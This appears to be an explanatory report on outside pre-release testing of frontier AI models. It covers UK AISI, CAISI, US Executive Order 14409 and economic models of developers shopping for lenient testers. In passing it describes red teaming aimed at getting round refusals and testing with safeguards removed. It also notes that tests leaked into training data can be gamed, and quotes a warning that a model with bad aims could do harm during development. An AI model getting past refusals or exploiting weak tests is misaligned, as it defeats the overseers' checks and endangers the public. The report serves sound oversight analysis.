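# Multiple AI testers and whether developers can shop among them

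## Who tests advanced AI models, and what can a developer choose?

In pre-release testing, an outside body examines an advanced AI model before the developer releases it to customers or the public. These models are the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, or close to it, and most are the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents. Governments took up the practice in late 2023, when Britain and the United States each announced an institute for it. Several other governments have followed, and a growing number of companies and non-profits do similar work.

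Testers look mainly for abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and carrying out long series of actions without human oversight. Very few have a legal right to see an unreleased model, so most examine what developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind agree to show them. A developer that dislikes one tester can often turn to another.

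### What a test needs and what it produces

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested models in its first year. Its cheapest method is a set of questions that software asks the model, with the answers then graded by software, usually against experts' rubrics. In agent tasks, the tester gives the model tools and a goal, often a "capture the flag" exercise in which it has to find a hidden item inside a target computer system. In red teaming, experts probe the model by hand, trying to get dangerous help from it or to get round its refusals. Uplift studies, which are slower still, compare how well people do a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as internet search.

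How many of these a tester can use depends mostly on time. UK AISI sorted its tests into three tiers, which it described as a work in progress. A light, automated pass runs in a few days, or one to two weeks including the time staff need to check and write up the results. A standard test, which adds new attacks devised for the particular model and some expert probing, takes another week or two. A deep test can take several weeks. Worrying results in one tier trigger the next. A developer that hands over a model four days before launch therefore leaves any tester time for a light test at most.

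A tester also needs more than the product customers will use. UK AISI asked for a "helpful-only" version, which follows instructions without the usual trained-in refusals, alongside the version meant for release. It also wanted to switch safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a narrow set of tasks. Without this access, a tester learns whether the refusals held up against its own staff for a week or two, but little about what the model could do for a patient attacker who got past them. UK AISI also wanted regular technical talks with the developer's own evaluators, access to their internal results, and guarantees that the developer would not log the tester's prompts.

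That last request protects the test. *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025), an interview with a former adviser at the American institute, describes how, once a test's answers leak into training data, a model can get every question right and still do badly on a slightly altered copy.

Testers usually produce a report or give the developer private feedback, and they rarely issue a pass or fail. UK AISI thought the science was too immature for its results to serve as certification. CAISI, the American government's tester, ran the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and published its evaluation in May 2026. It placed the model about eight months behind the leading American ones and called it the most capable Chinese system it had evaluated in those fields, but did not say whether anyone should use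 it.

A developer cannot shop for an easy pass where nobody awards passes, but it can still shop for a mild report, or simply for the right to announce that an outside body has examined its model.

### The testers and what their access rests on

The UK government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. It is a research body within government and has no regulatory powers. Developers give it access to their models voluntarily and can legally refuse.

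The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement agency. It started work in early 2024 as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under its current name in June 2025, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The taskforce in that title, called TRAINS, includes experts from Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and other parts of government.

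CAISI's access rests on agreements with individual companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024. These were memoranda of understanding, which usually create no enforceable duty. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* said they set a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after release. The institute planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements, in close collaboration with UK AISI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) later identified as gaps that the agreements made no provision for public transparency about the testing and did not include every frontier developer.

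The second gap narrowed on 5 May 2026, when CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that the earlier partnerships had been renegotiated to fit the Commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a Commerce spokesperson confirmed that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships continued under updated memoranda. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. According to NIST, developers "frequently" supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. That is a good sign for depth of access, but developers may not have done so every time, and the announcement did not list the models.

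Testing bodies elsewhere differ in their legal powers. Knight told Frazier and colleagues in mid-2025 that ten governments or blocs had an AI safety institute or something like one, and that only the EU AI Office was a regulator. The EU AI Office can compel access, while the others have to ask for it. South Korea is somewhere in between, since under a law taking effect in 2026 its institute evaluates models and other bodies handle enforcement. The institutes in Japan, Korea and Singapore also work on national security risks, as well as on how AI systems behave once local industries deploy them and on biases and harms specific to their own cultures. A developer that takes a model to two of these bodies may therefore face different tests, even if both are equally strict.

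Private evaluators have no public authority, so they gain access to models by contract or invitation. METR and Apollo Research are the best-known examples, and companies such as Scale AI also build and run tests. In *CAISI Letter*, an appeal to two White House officials, US Senator Budd (2026) wrote that the leading laboratories regularly partner with such groups.

All of this concerns models before release. After release, a tester can buy access like any other customer. If the developer also publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone with enough computing power can run the model and remove its safeguards. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered a Chinese model that its developer, Moonshot AI, had released on 16 July and planned to make downloadable within days. Testers still need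 the developer's consent to get access before release, or to test a closed model with its safeguards off.

### The American review under Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which opened a second American testing channel alongside CAISI's. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to build a classified benchmarking process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA, the country's signals-intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials whether a model's abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The agencies had the same 60 days to build a voluntary framework through which developers could ask for that determination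 and give the government early access to covered models.

The order provides for government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". These are partners chosen by the developer and the government together, who get the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Press accounts usually describe the access as 30 days before public release, but the release to partners, and so the government's access, may come well before that. The access period may also be short, because the order sets no minimum. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that an earlier draft had a 90-day window. The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance.

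The change was perhaps modest for developers already working with CAISI. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* judged the order largely an extension of existing industry practice to more federal agencies. The order was less favorable to CAISI. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for people considering government work, noted that NIST's only role under the order was to be consulted. A week after the signing, The Wall Street Journal reported that White House officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, and this report prompted Budd to write. CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared the following month. Either the reported instruction allowed some publications, perhaps those on Chinese models, or it did not last.

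The administration finished the framework at the start of August. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, could get no details about the metrics or how the government would report results. Officials reviewed the document with invited companies on 4 August and had no plans to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The administration still had not published it on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

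Most of what is publicly known about the contents comes from unnamed people who were briefed on the White House meetings or knew of the discussions. They told reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, though the last two conditions are not clearly defined. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are exempt. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, where only certain employees could use it and their use would be logged. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible. The exemption for open models may not be permanent, since Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials had told industry they were considering covering those models too.

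More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, relayed their argument that the secrecy favours the large laboratories that have read it. Stan, following reporting by Semafor, described smaller and open-source developers as largely excluded, but Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, listed "a variety of smaller companies" among those attending on 4 August. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported a worry that firms outside the briefings may not opt in because they know too little about what they would be joining. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objected that the NSA director both sets the threshold and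 decides who has crossed it, with no outside party able to catch mistakes.

The American review may be less voluntary in practice than it is under the order. In June the government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, which Forlini says effectively took them off the market, and it worked with Anthropic on security before they returned. OpenAI worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model the same month. After the June controls, a company may not feel free to decline an invitation, even if the order allows it to. If so, the American review is the one examination that a large American developer cannot easily skip, and its choice is mostly among the other testers.

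### What a developer can vary

Outside that review and the EU's rules, a developer has a good deal of choice. The table shows the range of options for each decision, though few real cases are at either extreme.

| Decision | Easier for the developer | Harder for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Which tester | None, or one with a narrow remit | Several, with different specialities |
| Which version | An early version that differs from the final one | The near-final model |
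| When | A few days before launch, or only afterwards | Several weeks before, with repeat tests |
| How deep | The finished product with safeguards on | Helpful-only version, fine-tuning, internal results |
| What the tester may publish | Nothing; feedback stays private | A full report, without the developer's approval |
| Form of release | One that falls outside a review's scope | One that falls inside it |

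Some of these conflict with each other. UK AISI considered doing most of its work on "proxy" models, earlier versions similar enough to the final one, because that would give it more time. It also conceded that nobody yet knew how to define "similar enough". American officials reportedly asked for a version close to release, which makes the result more relevant but leaves less time for testing. A developer could defend either choice in good faith, and an outsider who knew of only one such choice could not tell whether the developer had made it for convenience.

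On paper, a developer of a very capable model could leave the reported scope of the American framework by publishing the weights. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) classed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as closed, and Meta, Nvidia, the French company Mistral and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot as open. But publishing the weights means giving away the main product and permanently exposing the model to every tester in the world. A developer is unlikely to do that just to avoid 30 days with the NSA, especially when it can legally decline the 30 days anyway. The exemption probably matters more for firms that already meant to release openly.

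The US government may also limit developers' choice. Under the order, the government and the developer select the "trusted partners" together, and it was unclear in August whether foreign governments could qualify. The EU declined to comment to Axios, and Britain did not reply. If UK AISI needed that status to see a covered American model early, the developer could no longer decide alone whether to give it access.

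### Dependence, shopping and catering

*Access* means what a developer lets a tester use, for how long, and what the tester may publish. *Dependence* is how much a tester loses if a developer stops cooperating with it. UK AISI would mainly lose access to models before their public release, which is much of its reason for existing. A private evaluator could also lose income and reputation. The Federation of American Scientists proposed using federally funded research centres as independent assessors, partly because they take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. That avoids financial dependence, but a tester with a secure public budget can still depend heavily on a developer for access to its models.

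*Shopping* is choosing a tester in the expectation of leniency, or collecting several results and showing only the most favourable. The first form is hard to prove because it depends on the developer's motive. Horizon recounted that OpenAI and others argued in 2026 that a civilian agency should do the evaluation work instead of the NSA, and that OpenAI publicly pressed for CAISI to keep a role. A company might want that because CAISI's staff know its models, because it would rather not hand them to an intelligence agency, or because it expects more lenient testing. Only the last motive would make it shopping, and outsiders can't tell the three apart.

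The tester's half of the problem is *catering*, which means softening methods or findings to win or keep a developer's cooperation. A tester can do this without writing anything false in a report, for example by dropping an exercise the developer dislikes, accepting a shorter testing window, or agreeing to leave a finding in private feedback. It can happen without any threat from the developer if the tester worries enough about being allowed to test the next model.

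Shopping and catering are both narrower than regulatory capture, the process by which an industry comes to steer the body that oversees it, whether through lobbying, hiring, a shared outlook or control of information. Capture can happen to a sole regulator with full legal powers, while shopping for a lenient tester requires at least two testers and a developer free to choose between them. A single tester can still cater to a developer, since the developer may refuse testing altogether, but a rival tester gives the developer another option. Developers are also not the only ones who can weaken a tester. If White House officials did tell CAISI to stop publishing, that was control by its own government rather than shopping or catering.

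As the number of testers grows, some people expect each one to depend less on any one developer's goodwill. A developer gains less by shutting out one institute if it still faces the others, and the excluded institute may be able to use their findings. Others expect developers to take their models to the most accommodating tester, leading the rest to relax their terms to compete.

Who is right depends largely on whether customers, investors and governments are satisfied with one tester's favourable assessment or notice when a particular tester is missing. If the optimists are right, the record should show that testers that publish unwelcome findings mostly keep their access, or that a developer that cuts one off faces consequences in its dealings with the others. If the pessimists are right, it should show access moving over time towards the testers that ask for less.

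## Does a second tester make the first less dependent on developers?

People who test models describe their position as weak. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." Chan attributed short testing windows and limited access to the same cause. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that the leading developers largely decide what gets assessed, who assesses it, who pays and what the public learns.

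A second tester strengthens the first if developers need reports from both, but weakens it if a report from either one would satisfy the people developers want to impress.

### The case for several testers

If only one outside body has examined a model and it withholds a finding, the public may never learn of it. A second tester of the same model can publish what the first withheld. This protects against pressure from governments as well as developers. If White House officials did tell CAISI to stop publishing in June 2026, they had no power to give UK AISI the same order.

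Political pressure can still reach a foreign tester through the developers. Kelly (2026), citing Politico's sources, reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the White House had asked the two companies in September 2026 to hold new models back from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the administration dropped the request in October. A government that cannot silence a foreign tester may be able to cut off the tester's supply of models, but only if the developers are its own country's companies. Since several leading developers are American, having a foreign tester protects better against British pressure than against American pressure.

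Testers also know different things. The AI Security Institute argued in 2024 that state bodies can build national security information into their tests, and said it chose areas where government had something to add and others were not already working. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that an industry of private auditors would spare the public from relying entirely on governments' expertise, capacity and speed. Kalkar and colleagues add that competence in one field does not carry over to another, so an evaluator who can assess AI tutors in classrooms may be no use for assessing hacking.

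Finally, a second result helps people judge the first. UK AISI wrote that its expert red teams usually tried each scenario only once, and that nobody knew how close testers came to bringing out a model's full abilities. Another team, with different experts and techniques, may find what the first one missed. If the two disagree, readers at least learn that one of the results is fragile. Shared software makes this easier. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, UK AISI's free program for running tests.

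Even before any bargaining, adding a tester can reduce the others' access to the model. Testers told Axios that developers often give them a single connection to share with other testers, with a cap on its use. A developer could give each tester its own allowance, but that would take more computing power.

### What each side loses when talks fail

The terms a tester can get depend on how much it needs the developer and on what the developer would lose if talks failed. A developer may want a tester's report to reassure customers, please a government or find weaknesses in its own safeguards. A developer that wants the report more will grant more testing time, deeper access or more freedom to publish.

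Suppose a report from Tester A is worth 10 to a developer, in invented numbers and arbitrary units. If A is the only tester, the developer loses 10 by refusing it. Now suppose there is also a Tester B, whose report alone would be worth 7. The two reports overlap a lot, so together they are worth only 12. The developer can now refuse A, keep B's report, and lose only 5. A's work is as good as before, but the developer loses half as much by refusing it.

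Suppose instead that A and B examine different dangers, and that customers trust two reports together far more than either one alone. The two reports are now worth 20 together. If the developer refuses A, it has only B's report, worth 7. It therefore loses 13, which is more than it would lose by refusing A if B did not exist.

| How the reports combine | A alone | B alone | Both | Cost of refusing A | Cost of refusing B |
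|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They overlap | 10 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| Their values simply add up | 10 | 7 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| They complement each other | 10 | 7 | 20 | 13 | 10 |
| Either one will do | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the pair counts | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Economists call the overlapping reports *substitutes*, since one can partly replace the other. Reports are *complements* when each makes the other more valuable. The row where the values add up separates the two cases. B strengthens A if the pair is worth more than the sum of the two separate reports, and weakens A if the pair is worth less.

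The outcome also depends on how much the tester values access to the model. Suppose access is worth 8 to A, and the two sides split the gains evenly by trading concessions, such as an extra week of testing or a say over what A publishes, that hurt one side as much as they help the other. When A is the only tester, the developer's stake is 10, so there are 18 units to share. Each side gets 9, which means the developer gives A concessions worth 1. If an overlapping rival cuts the developer's stake to 5, there are only 13 units to share. Each side then gets 6.5, so A has to give up 1.5. A could well do this by softening its report, which would be a clear case of catering.

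A can recover if it has other developers to test. To get back its original concession of 1, it would have to reduce its own loss from 8 to 3. CAISI has moved in that direction, with agreements covering two companies in 2024 and five by May 2026. If all five mattered equally, CAISI would now lose a fifth of its access if one refused, instead of half, but they probably don't. UK AISI said in 2024 that it concentrated on models likely to match or pass the best available, and a tester with that aim loses far more when the leading developer shuts it out than when the fifth-placed one does.

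Testers could also bargain together. *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation* (Horn and Wolinsky, 1988) models a firm that has to reach agreement with two groups of workers, who decide beforehand whether to organise jointly. In the model, groups form one union if they can replace each other and stay separate if they complement each other.

In the example above, when the reports overlap, the developer risks losing 5 by refusing A and 2 by refusing B, a total of 7. If A and B agree that neither will test without the other, it risks losing 12. When the reports complement each other, the separate losses are 13 and 10, which add up to more than the 20 the pair is worth, so the testers would gain nothing by acting together. Testers want access rather than wages, but a refusal works in much the same way. Testers who do similar work have the most to gain from acting together, but they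 may also see each other as rivals.

### When one report will do

Whether two reports are substitutes depends as much on who reads them as on what they contain. If a large customer insists on seeing both reports before it buys, the developer needs both testers, even if their tests are nearly identical (the last row of the table). Two very different testers become interchangeable if readers only ask whether an outsider has tested the system.

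Current American policy leans towards asking each AI company for one tester. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord. Each company was to work with an "independent external auditor", who would assess whether its internal safety controls were working (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

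Under the accord, a company gets no added benefit from hiring a second auditor and faces no penalty for turning down any particular candidate. An audit firm that insists on publishing everything can therefore lose the job to one that doesn't. The accord's auditors will assess a company's controls, while UK AISI and CAISI examine models, so an auditor is not a direct replacement for either institute. Still, a developer that has hired an auditor can point to that auditor when people ask why it kept another tester out.

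Making audits compulsory would not by itself change this. Kalkar and colleagues describe an Illinois law that will require large developers to undergo an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028. Such a law gives developers a strong reason to have an auditor. But if any qualified auditor will satisfy it, each one is as replaceable as before and may have no more bargaining power. If the value of a report in the table's fourth row rises from 10 to 100, the developer still loses nothing by refusing A.

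Anyone who wants several testers therefore faces a trade-off. One tester can report what another suppresses only if both looked for the same thing, but a tester's bargaining strength usually comes from looking for things the others don't. If UK AISI stays out of areas that others cover, its work is harder to replace, but nobody can check it if it drops a finding. Testers can check each other and keep their bargaining strength only if governments or customers insist on overlapping reports. That means paying for some of the work twice and fitting it into testing windows that some testers say have already shrunk from weeks to days.

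### Does special expertise protect a tester?

Two testers seem to complement each other most clearly when one has access to classified information. An intelligence agency may know which attacks hostile states are preparing, and a private evaluator cannot design tests around information it isn't allowed to see. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews a proposal to divide the work along these lines. Private auditors would run standard benchmarks through ordinary access, while public auditors with security clearances would test for the most dangerous capabilities, which may require examining or retraining the model itself. A developer that turned away the public auditor could not get the same test elsewhere.

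Expertise gives a tester bargaining power only if the developer wants the result. A company can't advertise a classified finding, but it may still want to learn before release whether its model helps people make a weapon. Much of the value to the company, though, comes from staying on good terms with a government that can cause it trouble.

In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement but it would work with the government. Without that kind of government backing, a tester with better tests may have less influence than it hoped.

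Security clearances also tend not to carry across national borders. Scholefield and colleagues relay an argument that government institutes may be able to run tests needing deep access and high clearance only on models developed in their own country. Only the American government could then run classified hacking tests on an American developer's models. UK AISI might have equally good staff, but it could run only the tests that need no American clearance, and CAISI and private evaluators can run some of those too. This kind of specialisation would make one tester very hard to replace but wouldn't make the others much harder to replace.

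Unclassified expertise is probably even less durable. When testers use the same software and copy each other's methods, their results become easier to compare, and developers can more easily replace one tester with another. UK AISI has good reasons to give Inspect away, including lower costs for new testing firms, but some of those firms may later compete with it for access.

### Refusals that people notice, and tests after release

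The numbers so far don't include the embarrassment of refusing. A refusal is unremarkable when few developers accept outside testing, but once most of its rivals have accepted, a developer that refuses may look as if it has something to hide. Suppose this embarrassment adds 6 to the developer's loss from refusing. In the overlapping case, it then loses 11 instead of 5 by refusing A, which is more than A's report was worth when A was the only tester and refusals drew no attention.

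This seems right as far as it goes, but refusing is embarrassing because many other developers accept. Having many testers may make it less embarrassing, since a developer can answer criticism by pointing to a report from B. People also have to learn of a refusal for it to embarrass the developer. The press did notice in September, when Kelly counted the episode as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to UK AISI. But the story came from unnamed sources, and the White House's request gave the companies an explanation unrelated to leniency. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that no British mechanism requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a developer declines to give pre-release access.

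A short testing window is even harder for outsiders to notice than a refusal, so a developer worried about bad press could let in every tester but give each too little time. Testers have complained to Axios about having days instead of weeks, which could be a sign of this, but rushed release schedules would lead to the same complaints.

A second objection is that some testers can get by if a developer refuses them. The UK AI Security Institute has public funding and can test models that are already public. It tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that their hacking abilities roughly matched those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest further work for the institute, such as helping British testing firms become trusted suppliers, and note that it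 already faces growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits. A tester with this much other work might well have reduced its loss from 8 to 3.

But tests on public models only partly replace early access. Open models show roughly what the best closed ones could do some months ago. When a tester examines a closed model after launch, customers already have it. Researchers outside government who probe models also risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes. UK AISI is presumably less exposed to lawsuits than a university group.

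The fallback may also be getting weaker. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued in remarks quoted by Axios that testing just before public release comes too late, because a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or the developer's own tests. In October 2026, UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* similarly said that risks were now emerging earlier, during development. No tester can study a model at that stage without its developer's help, even if the tester's budget is secure.

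## How would shopping among testers work?

Shopping can mislead the public even when no tester has made concessions in bargaining to keep its access. Economists have modelled shopping among credit rating agencies, technical standards bodies and academic journals, which all evaluate products for an audience that doesn't choose the evaluator. The models differ on how much harm competition among evaluators does, largely because they make different assumptions about how much the audience knows.

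### Honest testers are enough

Suppose three testers can each clear or reject an AI model. Each clears an unsafe model with probability 0.2, and their mistakes are independent. The developer visits them in turn and stops as soon as one clears the model. All three reject an unsafe model with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so one of them clears it with probability 1 − 0.512 = 0.488. Shopping among the testers therefore raises the chance that an unsafe model is cleared from 20% to almost 49%.

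If all three testers have to clear the model, an unsafe one gets through with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. But this rule also holds back more safe models. If each tester clears a safe model with probability 0.9, all three clear it with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so the rule holds back about 27 of every 100 safe models, compared with 10 for a single tester.

| Rule | Unsafe model gets through | Safe model gets through |
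|---|---|---|
| One assigned tester | 20% | 90% |
| Any one of three | 48.8% | 99.9% |
| At least two of three | 10.4% | 97.2% |
| All three | 0.8% | 72.9% |

A two-out-of-three rule beats a single tester on both counts. Having three testers is useful, then, as long as all three results count.

These figures depend heavily on the testers' mistakes being independent, but AI testers share software, methods and sometimes staff backgrounds. Suppose the three testers have the same blind spots and reach the same result half the time, and make independent mistakes the other half. An unsafe model then passes at least one tester 34% of the time instead of 49%, but it passes all three 10% of the time instead of 0.8%. A safe model passes all three 81% of the time instead of 73%. Shared blind spots therefore somewhat reduce the gain from shopping, but greatly reduce the protection that a unanimous result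 provides. If the testers always made the same mistakes, every row of the table would match the first.

Most AI testers report measurements instead of clearing or rejecting a model, but a developer can select among measurements too. Suppose several testers score how dangerous a model's hacking ability is, with lower scores being safer. Suppose also that their errors are independent, average zero, follow a bell curve and have the same spread. If the developer publishes only the lowest score, it will be below the true score by an average of 0.56 standard deviations with two testers, 0.85 with three and 1.16 with five. If the true score is 50 and the standard deviation is 10 points, the lowest of three scores will average about 41.5 and the lowest of five about 38.4.

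The second score gains the developer 5.6 points, the third another 2.8 and the fifth only 1.3, so a developer can get most of the benefit from a few testers. Correlated errors also reduce the gain, multiplying it by √(1 − *r*), where *r* is the correlation between any two testers' errors. At a correlation of 0.5, the best of three scores is about 6 points too favourable instead of 8.5.

Skreta and Veldkamp's *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009) applies this idea to credit ratings. In its model, a company selling an investment privately collects ratings from agencies and chooses which to publish. Every agency gives an honest, unbiased forecast, but investors take the published ones at face value, so they overpay. According to Farhi, Lerner and Tirole's *Fear of Rejection?* (2013), selective publication matters more in this model when agencies make more mistakes.

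The noisier the tests, the more a developer can gain by choosing among testers, even if all the testers are honest. This is worrying because AI testing is such a young science.

### When testers can shade their results

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, allow the rating agencies to lie. In their model, a company wants to sell an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad, and a bad one may default. The game has five steps:

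1. One or two agencies post their fees.
2. Each agency receives an imperfect private signal of the investment's quality and proposes a good or bad rating.
3. The company sees the proposed ratings, pays for any it wants published, and sets a price for the investment.
4. Investors decide how much to buy. Sophisticated investors understand everyone's incentives. Trusting investors believe whatever rating they see and read nothing into a missing one.
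5. If the investment defaults, investors discover whether an agency lied, and they ignore a liar's ratings from then on.

The company never pays for a bad rating, so an agency earns its fee only by proposing a good one. It inflates its ratings when

fee for a good rating > chance of being caught × future profits lost.

Agencies are more likely to inflate ratings when many investors are trusting, because a good rating then raises the price more and the agency can charge more for it. They are also more likely to do so during booms, when defaults are rare, and for clients who bring a lot of business.

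In this model, the immediate gain from lying is larger for a monopolist than for an agency with a competitor, even though the company could leave for the competitor. A second good rating adds less to the investment's price than the first, so two competing agencies can each charge less for one. But a monopolist probably also has more future profits to lose by lying, which gives it a stronger reason to be honest.

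Competition does harm mainly by allowing shopping. With two honest agencies, a bad investment has two chances of getting a good rating by mistake, and the company can withhold the other rating. Bolton and colleagues compare the total gains to everyone involved, valuing what trusting investors buy at its real worth. Total gains are higher with one honest agency than with two honest agencies the company can choose between. But two honest agencies are better than a single lying one, and one or two lying agencies are worse than none.

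The best arrangement they consider keeps both agencies and makes the company buy both ratings. The agencies then have no reason to lie, and investors get all the information available. This suggests that the problem is the company's freedom to drop a rating, not the number of agencies.

In other models, competition can increase rating inflation. Camanho, Deb and Liu (2010), in *Credit Rating and Competition*, also model agencies that weigh fees against reputation, and find that they inflate ratings more when they have a rival. Wang and Xu (2015) find the same when the company pays for publication, but the effect reverses if agencies can publish ratings that nobody requested. AI testers can publish unrequested evaluations of an AI model once it is public, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro, but not before its release.

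A government institute collects no fee, but the prospect of access to future models can give it the same incentive to soften a report. An institute that does so risks being proved wrong if the model later turns out to be dangerous. For rare catastrophes, that risk may be too remote to deter anyone. It probably does more to deter careless claims about a model's safeguards, which outside researchers can check soon after release.

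Removing the reward for a favourable result may not be enough either. In Bouvard and Lévy's *Two-sided reputation in certification markets* (2013), sellers pay a fixed fee in advance, whatever the outcome. The certifier cannot change a result, but it can secretly vary how much effort it puts into making its test accurate. Good sellers want an accurate test, while bad sellers want one reputable enough to impress buyers but inaccurate enough to miss their flaws. Since the certifier earns more when more sellers apply, it profits most from a middling reputation for accuracy, and a certifier that buyers consider very accurate has a reason to make its test less accurate.

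Competition between certifiers can raise or lower their accuracy. If each seller can use only one certifier, good sellers choose the more accurate one and bad sellers follow them, so competition raises accuracy. If sellers can cheaply hold several certificates, they apply to both certifiers. Two independent checks might together catch so many bad sellers that those sellers stop applying, and each certifier compensates by being less accurate.

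AI developers can use several testers, so the less hopeful case seems to fit AI testing better. The fit is imperfect because an AI tester usually cares more about seeing the few leading models than about having many clients. But a tester that drops an exercise developers dislike and honestly reports the results of the rest is doing roughly what Bouvard and Lévy describe.

### When a developer would choose a strict tester

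The developers discussed so far want a lenient tester, but a developer that has to persuade sceptics may want one with a reputation for being tough. Lerner and Tirole (2006) study this choice in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*. A tougher certifier is less likely to endorse a product, but its endorsement is more convincing.

The players are the sponsor of a technology, a range of certifiers and the technology's potential users. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, set out the equations from an earlier draft of the model. A user's benefit from adopting the technology is

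*U* = *a* + *b* + *c*,

where *a* is how good the proposal looks to everyone, *b* is hidden quality that only the certifier can discover, and *c* is any concession the sponsor makes to users, such as a cheaper licence. The sponsor first chooses a certifier and a concession. The certifier then learns *b* and decides whether to endorse. Users adopt an endorsed proposal if they expect to benefit on average.

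Certifiers differ in how much weight, α, they give to the sponsor's profit, π. A certifier endorses the proposal if *a* + *b* + *c* + απ is at least zero. A certifier that cares only about users has an α of zero, and one with a higher α is friendlier to the sponsor. Users know each certifier's α.

Take an invented case with no concessions, in which *b* is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 10. Suppose the proposal looks slightly bad, with *a* = −2. It benefits users only if *b* is above 2, so a certifier that cared only about users would endorse it 40% of the time. But users will adopt an endorsed proposal as long as *b* averages at least 2 among the proposals that get endorsed. A certifier that endorses whenever *b* is above −6 just meets that condition, since values from −6 to 10 average 2. The sponsor picks that certifier and gets endorsed 80% of the time.

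If the proposal looks worse, with *a* = −4, the endorsed values of *b* have to average 4. The sponsor then needs a certifier that rejects any proposal with *b* below −2, and its chance of endorsement falls to 60%. This matches the general result that sponsors of weaker-looking proposals choose stricter certifiers and make larger concessions.

By analogy, an AI developer with a poor safety record would gain little from a tester that everyone considers lenient. It would do better with a strict one, and might have to concede stronger safeguards or a later release. A developer that people already trust could use a friendlier tester without deceiving anyone.

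Still, half of the proposals endorsed in the first example leave users worse off, because *b* lies between −6 and 2. Users accept that risk because the other half make up for it. With AI, many of the people at risk don't get to choose whether to accept it. A company might reasonably buy a very capable coding model despite some chance that it also helps criminals attack hospitals, but the hospitals never agreed to that risk. So a tester that satisfies a developer's customers may be too lenient for everyone else.

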